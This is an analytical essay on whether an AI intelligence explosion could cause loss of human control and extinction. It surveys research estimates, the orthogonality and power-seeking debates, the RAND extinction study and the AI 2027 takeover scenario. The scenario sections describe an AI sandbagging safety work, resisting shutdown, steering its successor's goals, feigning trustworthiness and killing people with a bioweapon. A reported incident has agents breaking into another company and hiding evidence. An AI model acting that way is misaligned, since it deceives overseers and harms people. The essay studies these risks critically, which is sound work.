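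This is an illustration more than a forecast. The same series of doublings reaches infinity about two months later, so the tenfold speed-up occurs close to the point where the model stops describing anything real. The λ value of 1.40 is also doubtful, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ in the standard model is at most 1. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about three years with a λ of 0.6.

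The calculation may be too cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and assumes that full automation brings no immediate speed-up. Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and models in one test of AI research tasks used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That works out to about 20 million AI researchers, compared with the few thousand people that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

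The estimates of r have two other weaknesses. First, Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they defined the field too narrowly, they missed people in neighbouring fields who contributed to it, and if they defined it too broadly, they counted people who did not. Either mistake distorts r if the number of missing or extra researchers grew at a different rate from the rest. Second, the estimates track the fall in the computing power needed to *train* a system of a given quality, but the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing power needed to *run* each one. Nobody knows whether research reduces the two at similar rates.

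More importantly, the estimates come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some improvements work well only with a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it uses little. Forethought cut its own estimate of r roughly in half because of this problem, and a cut that large would put all three of Ho and Whitfill's central values below 1.

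Other errors could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore gains from work after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools better. They also leave out Tadepalli's point that many weak researchers can't always replace a strong one. Economists have tested these equations mainly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested them at anything like the speed of an intelligence explosion.

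### Computing power, data and time

The most important unsettled question is how much computing power useful experiments need. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose an experiment must use at least a hundredth of the computing power of a full training run to reveal anything about the best models. The chips needed for one full run could then do at most a hundred experiments. Better software would not raise this number, because developers would use the savings to train a more powerful model, which would require larger experiments. Even with millions of AI researchers, the number of experiments would still be limited by the available chips.

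If small experiments can predict what works at large scale, the limit mostly disappears. OpenAI made such predictions about GPT-4, and AI researchers might learn to make better ones. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and ask for data that only AI companies have, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

METR did see such data at Anthropic, and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or training data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is probably the best evidence available against a near-term limit. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The experts are also less independent of each other than they seem from the number of papers. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of r, the study of experimental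 computing power and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and also contributed to METR's assessment.

Training data could run short too. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that know more than they do. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this shortage by letting models try many solutions and learn from the ones that work. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change code and quickly see whether the result improves. It is harder to use in biology, where an experiment on living cells may take weeks and have ambiguous results. An explosion might therefore begin in AI research and spread slowly, or not at all, to subjects that rely on physical experiments.

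Some tasks may stay hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude spends about 80% of its sessions waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make those sessions about five times as fast, which gives companies a strong reason to take people out of the process. In a mathematical model, an explosion can happen despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow everything else.

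Long training runs are the last obstacle that Chan and colleagues consider. A run can take three months or more, which allows at most four generations of fully retrained models a year. Developers could train models faster, as Forethought suggests, or keep improving the same model after its main training. There is no direct evidence on how far either method can go.

### The argument from sixty years without an explosion

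A sceptic can reply that people have predicted an intelligence explosion since Good and it has never happened. El Louadi (2025) made this case in *Humanity in the Age of AI* at the end of November 2025. He wrote that sixty years after Good's paper, no system had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and that experiments attempting it had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off.

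This point still stands, since Anthropic reports no fully autonomous research and METR's interviewees said that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. But the sixty years are weak evidence, because for most of them no machine could do AI research at all. Chan and colleagues note that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks lasting seconds, and that by 2026 they could complete some that take human experts hours to days. The hypothesis is about what happens once machines are good at this work, so it has been testable for perhaps three years.

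El Louadi also argued that people had conceived every major breakthrough between 2023 and 2025. That argument is weaker now, because in one recent Anthropic project AI agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. However, setting the direction may be the hardest part, and El Louadi was referring to the invention of new kinds of AI system, which is different from designing experiments.

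Events have gone most clearly against his claim that progress had been smooth, with no sign of acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers almost exactly the year after he wrote, and even its low value of 1.3 is an increase. His evidence was also weak at the time. He calculated the line for "observed" progress in his chart from the growth in computing power, using a known relationship between computing power and performance, rather than taking it directly from test results. The line would therefore have looked smooth even if AI had begun to speed up the invention of better algorithms.

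His final argument was that progress was becoming more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The rise in spending is a fair point and fits the worry that AI progress still depends on ever more chips. The falling gains are much less informative, because scores can't exceed 100% and yearly gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

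### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research.

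They disagreed about what would happen next, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased systems, but many also have careers and money that depend on the technology's success. This makes the difference between the groups hard to interpret, and with so few participants, the views expressed may not be typical of either group. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and they found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. Researchers who dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion may have been less willing to spend an hour discussing it.

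Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the AI systems most useful for research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The more common expectation has held up well. A year later, Anthropic was using unreleased models to speed up its research.

### When an explosion might begin

Forecasts mostly extend recent trends. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. This length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the faster trend continued, AI would be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They believe full automation of AI research within a few years is a possibility worth taking seriously, but they do not predict it.

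Others expect it sooner. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without human direction or approval between 2027 and 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

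We should be less confident in these dates than their agreement suggests, because several are based on the same few companies and the same short period of rapid change. Anthropic's figure for the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and extrapolating from so few months of data can give almost any date. The tasks AI has taken over so far are also probably the easier ones. Most of the forecasts concern the automation of research, which is only the point at which r begins to matter.

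## Why rapid progress could remove the chance to correct mistakes

Premise 2 is that humans could lose control of AI systems during an intelligence explosion. People have often made new technology safe by trial and error, which works only if they survive the early failures and have time to learn from them. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the argument that AI may produce very rapid changes, and that the faster things change, the harder it is for groups of people to review, prepare, negotiate and adjust course. Events could move so fast that human safety efforts have almost no effect, even though those efforts may be what prevents arbitrarily bad outcomes.

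AI Impacts, a research group, also lists two objections. The first is that the destruction of humanity is implausible, so the burden of proof could be high. The second, which seems fair, is that the same argument would support worry about many technologies. To show that AI is a special case, one has to explain which safeguards speed would weaken, and why AI systems would do anything that needed correcting.

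### How speed adds danger

Some risks can grow faster than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Suppose AI cuts the design time of either to a week, but making and distributing a vaccine still takes a year. An attacker could then design about fifty viruses in the time it takes to protect a population against one. The order of discoveries matters too, because developers might build a model that can help design a pathogen before they know how to prevent its misuse.

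Computer security is less one-sided, because attack and defence both happen largely in software. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack, although slow procedures inside organisations could still hold defenders back. If a hospital needs a month to install a software fix, it gains little from AI writing the fix in a minute. Ord expects a similar imbalance in AI development, where self-improvement would probably speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside AI companies, or society's ability to understand what is happening.

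As AI takes over research, people may also lose the expertise they need to judge it. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments have fewer chances to notice problems, and may eventually be unable to recognise them. Companies could ask other AI systems to check the work, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They also report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

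Requiring human approval may not help much. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives the example of a judge who must decide on bail after a computer program labels the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar task, people will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that is recommending an even more capable one. Conitzer also considers AI that uses concepts people don't have. Even if such a system sought human feedback, getting it might be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

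A fault in one system could also spread to its successors. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones, since it would be helping to build them. Retraining the original system would then no longer solve the problem. However, the misaligned system would have to know how to give a successor the goals it wanted, which human developers find difficult. If it couldn't do that, it might prefer not to build a successor, as Good suspected of his selfish machine.

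Larger jumps between models would leave society little chance to learn from systems that are capable enough to do some harm but too weak to do irreparable harm. If a company still finishes a new model every four months when research becomes ten times as fast, each model will represent more than three years of progress at the old pace.

If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead over competitors would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks this makes one developer more likely to win outright. Chan and colleagues add that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten it or attack first. Leaders would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize power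 if AI performed key functions of the state.

In those cases some humans would still control the AI, so this is not loss of control in the strict sense. But a developer that fears losing the race has a reason to spend less time on safety. Conitzer describes a meeting in October 2026 where people compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each company or country would do better by starting it. Some attendees rejected the comparison.

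All this explains why people might fail to correct a dangerous system, but not why the system would be dangerous to begin with.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that we can't count on a superintelligence to be wise enough not to harm anybody. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have an enormous amount of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

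*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible from the much stronger claim that all pairings are about equally likely. Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis supports only the weaker claim, which is about what is possible. It doesn't establish how likely developers are to build a superintelligence with harmful goals, because they don't choose goals at random.

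Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the premises use different senses of the word, we can't combine them to conclude that superintelligence is dangerous.

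Müller and Cannon use chess to show the difference. A program that only searches for good moves can play better than any human without threatening anyone, because it considers nothing outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that more computing power, or the death of its opponents, would help it win. But people who can think about the wider situation can also question the goal. An adult might let a child win, or stop playing to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI that could reason from winning at chess to killing everyone would be unable to ask whether winning was worth it.

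Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could ask this, but would answer by its own standards. Suppose an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and will almost always keep the one it has. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI promises the first AI a mountain of paperclips if it switches and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if it doesn't. The first AI then changes its goal, but does so for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, although he leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths.

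In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung responds to an argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Some philosophers believe that people can't sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If they are right, and a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it seems that it would also be motivated to act on them. Dung answers that these philosophers are making a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. They can accept that an ethics professor might give excellent moral advice without being motivated to follow it, but would deny that the professor was making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips. These philosophers could only conclude that it had never really judged killing to be wrong.

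Häggström and Dung seem right that a capable mind could reflect on its goals without becoming kinder. But their replies work best for an AI with a single fixed goal. Humans revise their goals, and Häggström says it is open to debate whether humans have final goals. An AI that acquired a mixture of conflicting aims in training might reflect on its goals in a more human way.

Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning moral values and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other. If so, most ways of building a superintelligence might also make it sensitive to moral considerations. As evidence against this, Dung cites reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them and can make them excellent at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles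 indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

### Whether most goals lead to power

An AI could be dangerous without wanting to hurt anyone. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is survival, because an agent usually can't do much for its goal after somebody switches it off. Another is keeping the goal itself unchanged, which Bostrom thought could matter more than survival for software, because software can copy itself or move to another machine. An AI might therefore accept being replaced by a system with the same goal, which makes the worry about corrupted successors more plausible. Gaining resources is usually included too, and later writers have treated many of these aims as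 forms of power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- Many are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, which is much harder to establish than the others. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

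In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to make the thesis precise. To represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants, he gives it randomly generated preferences over the possible outcomes and works out which options it would probably choose. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option with the best average result by its own standards. The amount of power an option provides often doesn't settle the choice. If an agent can control either a bank or a laboratory, for example, we need to know its goals to predict which it will pick. But absolute power would let it bring about whichever outcome it liked best, so almost any goal would favour that option. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

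This result gives another reason why speed matters. An AI slightly ahead of many others has little chance of absolute power, but an intelligence explosion might give one system a very large lead. As in Thorstad's bank example, however, an agent that strongly disliked seizing power would not count an outcome as good if it had to seize power to get there, even with such a lead. Whether an AI would have this aversion depends on its training.

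### What training produces

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training an AI system does not ensure that it has the goals its developers intend. Thorstad describes two ways training can fail to do this. In the first, developers reward the wrong thing. One system earned rewards for minimising the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In the second, developers reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal. Developers trained one system to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

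Developers may not notice such faults, because the inner workings of advanced systems are hard to interpret, and a system that wanted power would have a reason to hide that. Conitzer discusses a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which an AI's thoughts turn into something like a different language, with different concepts as well as different words, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts no longer detect them. The story shows how a fault could escape detection, but it isn't evidence that training would produce an AI that wanted to take over.

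Thorstad accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would fear it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little whether it disempowered humanity, or want something else so much that it outweighed this concern. Thorstad argues that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal is nearly that severe, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects such errors to become rarer as AI grows more capable and trains on a wider range of situations.

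Thorstad also tested a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When he proposed this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That conversation is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model knew the right answer. As Dung argues, understanding morality is different from being motivated by it, and a system with hidden aims would probably have answered the same way. Thorstad's point about scale is much stronger. Disempowering humanity is a far greater failure than collecting too many keys, and defenders of the argument have to explain why training would go that badly wrong. However, AI systems that act on their own for long periods have since given more cause for concern than GPT-4o did in conversation.

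### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their cybersecurity tests and worked together to break into another company, Hugging Face. According to Chan and colleagues, they did so to obtain private information.

The incident looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had a limited task, and gaining access, working together and hiding the evidence could all have helped them complete it. The incident also shows that restrictions can fail for many AI agents at once, but not that these agents wanted lasting power over anyone.

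The incident is weaker evidence about superhuman systems, because a more capable AI might have left no trace, or might have understood what its developers wanted and never attempted the attack.

### Reasons to expect more time

People already use a lot of software that far outperforms them. AI Impacts notes that this doesn't generally disempower them, even when the software makes many decisions on their behalf. This is a good reason to doubt that superior ability is enough for an AI to take control. But most existing software, such as chess programs, works within narrow limits, so this evidence is less reassuring about systems that can choose their own methods across a wide range of tasks.

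AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions respond. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in democratic deliberation. Some people at the leading companies hope to automate alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Conitzer welcomes AI's help with this but thinks *fully* automating it is a contradiction in terms, because people would still have to do one last piece of alignment research, building the AI that does the rest, and get it right. He thinks such a system would be better than nothing, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

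Even AI that is superhuman in general may not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations all take time. Conitzer quotes a similar point from an Anthropic post, that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. These delays would give people more time to adapt to new technology, but offer less protection against loss of control, which could begin on a company's own computers before anything changed outside the company.

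Competition could stop any one developer from getting too far ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI technology could help preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month delay would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. The spread of technology would therefore protect people least in the fastest explosions, unless the delay shrank too.

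Also, more time would help only if people knew how to use it. At the October meeting, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because the members had very different scenarios in mind.

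Gradual progress would make it easier to find and correct mistakes while AI systems are still weak. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger.

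Christiano's change of mind deserves some weight because he had long held the more optimistic view and knows the arguments for it well, though it is not direct evidence of how AI systems will behave. His warning doesn't necessarily mean he now expects a sudden leap in capabilities, since people could also lose control gradually by handing research over to AI faster than they learn to check its work.

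## Scenarios that end in extinction, collapse or disempowerment

Premise 3 is that losing control of AI systems could lead to human extinction or disempowerment. In some scenarios an AI system pursues goals of its own, and in others people use AI against one another. The scenarios also differ in how suddenly the damage comes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as an abrupt AI takeover, from accumulative ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes accumulative loss of control as a build-up of less severe disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event could be one that a more resilient society would have withstood.

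Takeover, misuse of weapons, war and a seizure of power are mostly decisive risks. Gradual disempowerment is accumulative.

### Takeover: the race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents a month-by-month takeover scenario, concrete enough for critics to say where they thought it went wrong. It has two endings, and Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the "race" ending more plausible.

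A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By January 2027 its newest system, Agent-2, triples the pace at which the company finds better algorithms. China steals Agent-2, so the leading Chinese company is soon only a few months behind OpenBrain. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

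Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training could not distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty. Agent-4's resulting goals are roughly to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Agent-3, an older system that monitors it, then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety problems, which suggests that Agent-4 has been doing that work badly on purpose. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese company is two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

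Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December Agent-5 is advising senior officials, who come to depend on it. It might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gains power by being useful. In 2028 robots start building factories that produce more robots, in special zones where the United States and China let the machines operate without restrictions for fear of falling behind. The two countries, unaware that both their AI systems are misaligned, also agree to hand over control to a merged AI that is supposed to serve them both. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

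Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, discussed this ending with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He put the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the killing. For most of the time in between, life seems basically fine for most people.

Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain, unlike the rogue AI in many older stories. Lifland explained that an escaped system might get caught and would have few chips to run on, because the leading companies control most of them. A system that stays can use the company's chips, shape its successor and eventually advise the government. Its best strategy is to look trustworthy, so people who watch only for escapes would miss the danger.

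The final killing is the most doubtful step in the scenario. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would hardly hinder such an AI, perhaps slightly delaying its industrial growth, so even a faint concern for humans might be enough for it to spare them. If it did, the scenario would end in disempowerment instead of extinction.

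Filan questioned an earlier step, asking why Agent-4 succeeds on its first attempt at giving its successor the goals it wants when people find this so hard. Lifland replied that Agent-4 would put perhaps a thousand times as much high-quality thought into the problem, and that passing on its existing goals may be easier than instilling different ones. The first reply seems reasonable for a system this capable, but the second is more speculative. If both are wrong, Agent-4 would have good reason to delay its successor or try to escape, and people would have a better chance of noticing.

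The scenario's timeline depends on an intelligence explosion. If progress were slower, a misaligned system could still take over, but developers and rivals would have more time to respond. Lifland thought a misaligned AI would find escape less attractive if several companies were equally advanced, partly because people could use the other systems to watch for it.

So far, the real pace of AI research has been close to the pace in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI roughly doubles OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress around the end of 2026, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic that autumn, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The match is little evidence for the later steps, because *AI 2027* describes its forecasts as much less reliable after 2026.

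### Whether an AI could kill everyone: the RAND study

Killing every human being is much harder than killing most of them. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which a single convincing scenario would refute. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

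The RAND team began with nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the three ways the team thought AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government could include AI in its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive officials with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI could gain control of the weapons without authorisation. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

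Engineered pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a deliberate attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill them too, while the workers who kept its power stations and data centres running were dying. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but would not rule it out.

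The third threat was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Vermeer's team thought people could survive an acceleration of ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and releasing less of them by weight than the plastic people produce each year could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but was unsure what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to produce the chemicals on a very large scale and hide both the purpose and the effects of doing so.

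In all three cases, the team concluded, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks extinction by these routes could not happen by accident, but he finds it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He supports AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics, but opposes halting AI development. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports on a RAND panel where two of his colleagues doubted that AI was currently an irreversible threat, citing human resilience, while two others considered it a threat to humanity's future.

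The four requirements explain why *AI 2027* ends slowly. In late 2027, Agent-5 is already good at persuasion and concealment, but it still depends on people to run the physical world. The robot factories of 2028 and 2029 give it control of physical systems and the ability to survive without people.

The study is less informative about a superintelligence that already governs, as the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group points out that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. In May 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had won control in a similar way could then wipe out humanity by any means, over any length of time. The survivors in RAND's study hide in isolated places and hope that the attacking AI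 loses power, which would be little help if it already ran the power stations.

The criticism is sound, because RAND tested whether an AI could destroy a functioning society by direct attack, while *AI 2027* describes an AI that first gets society to hand over its defences. The Rotterdam comparison is imperfect, though, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and most of them expected to survive.

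A superintelligence could also cause extinction without aiming to, just as someone who drains a marsh to build houses kills frogs without meaning to. Lifland imagined a robot economy that grew until it boiled the oceans, which would kill everyone left on Earth whether or not the AI cared about them. RAND's finding that extinction requires intent applies to the three threats its team examined, which did not include industrial growth on that scale. The team did consider combinations of threats, and noted that a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if the attacker also used nuclear weapons against the survivors.

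### The objection that nobody can name a path

Some commenters on the Observatory's article were unconvinced because it gave no concrete example. One argued that a rogue AI, however intelligent, would have only a limited set of tools, so people who believe it could cause extinction should name a strategy that would work.

The usual reply is an analogy with chess. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but she can confidently predict that she will lose. *AI 2027* uses the same comparison for the later part of its scenario, which requires guessing the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans. It offers a guess anyway, on the grounds that ending the story with an unexplained victory would make it much less useful.

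The reply does show that the beginner is not safe even if she finds a defence against every attack she can think of. Similarly, three RAND researchers' failure to find a reliable route to extinction is only weak evidence that a far more intelligent planner would fail too.

But the analogy does not prove that a winning move exists. A grandmaster with only a king left cannot checkmate anybody, and no amount of intelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. We know that grandmasters beat beginners because they have done it countless times, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. The analogy also assumes that the AI is playing against us, which premise 2 has to establish, and it leaves open whether losing means extinction or life under a government of machines.

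Someone who uses the chess argument therefore still needs evidence about how strong AI's position is. They can ask about three of RAND's requirements without knowing the AI's plan: how much physical infrastructure it controls, how well it deceives people, and whether it could run without them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Recent incidents have shown some of these behaviours, but they don't show that AI could run an economy by itself.

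Describing a path in great detail creates the opposite problem, because each uncertain step makes the whole story less likely, just as each uncertain premise weakens the argument. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals of the AI in *AI 2027* a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Vividness does not make a scenario likely, but doubts about one scenario are not a good reason to dismiss premise 3, since many others could end the same way.

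### Misuse of weapons

People could also cause a catastrophe with AI systems that do exactly what they are told. Misuse, war and a seizure of power do not require the loss of control described in premise 2, so methods for making AI obedient would not prevent them.

In the misuse scenario, AI speeds up research that has both peaceful and military uses. A model that can help design a weapon becomes available before reliable safeguards exist, or someone steals the model or removes its safeguards. A state, a terrorist group or one determined person then uses it to build a weapon that would once have required a large team of specialists, and attacks before others have a defence.

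The Observatory quotes the RAND team's judgement that a variety of human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future. The scenario is weakest at the step from an attack to extinction. Very few people want to kill everyone, including their own families and supporters, and those who do would have the same difficulty as RAND's hypothetical AI in reaching isolated communities. They would also find it harder than the AI to continue the attack while society collapsed.

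Mass death and perhaps the collapse of civilisation are therefore more likely than extinction. But a collapse could lead to extinction indirectly. According to the RAND report, a small surviving population might face a high risk of dying out because it would be so vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The scenario would then be accumulative, since an event that eight billion people would easily survive might wipe out a few thousand.

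Misuse does not require an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-1 could already offer substantial help to terrorists in late 2025, long before the explosion. An explosion would increase the danger by leaving less time to build defences. *AI 2027* also describes a less obvious danger, in which the predicted attacks never happen, and by the end of 2027 people remember the warnings as scaremongering and pay less attention to warnings about Agent-5.

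### War over a decisive lead

War could break out before anyone has a superintelligence. Suppose one state sees that a rival's AI research is accelerating and expects that within a year the rival will be able to disable its defences. It could accept this, negotiate, or attack the rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can. The rival might expect such an attack and strike first. Either strike could escalate into nuclear war.

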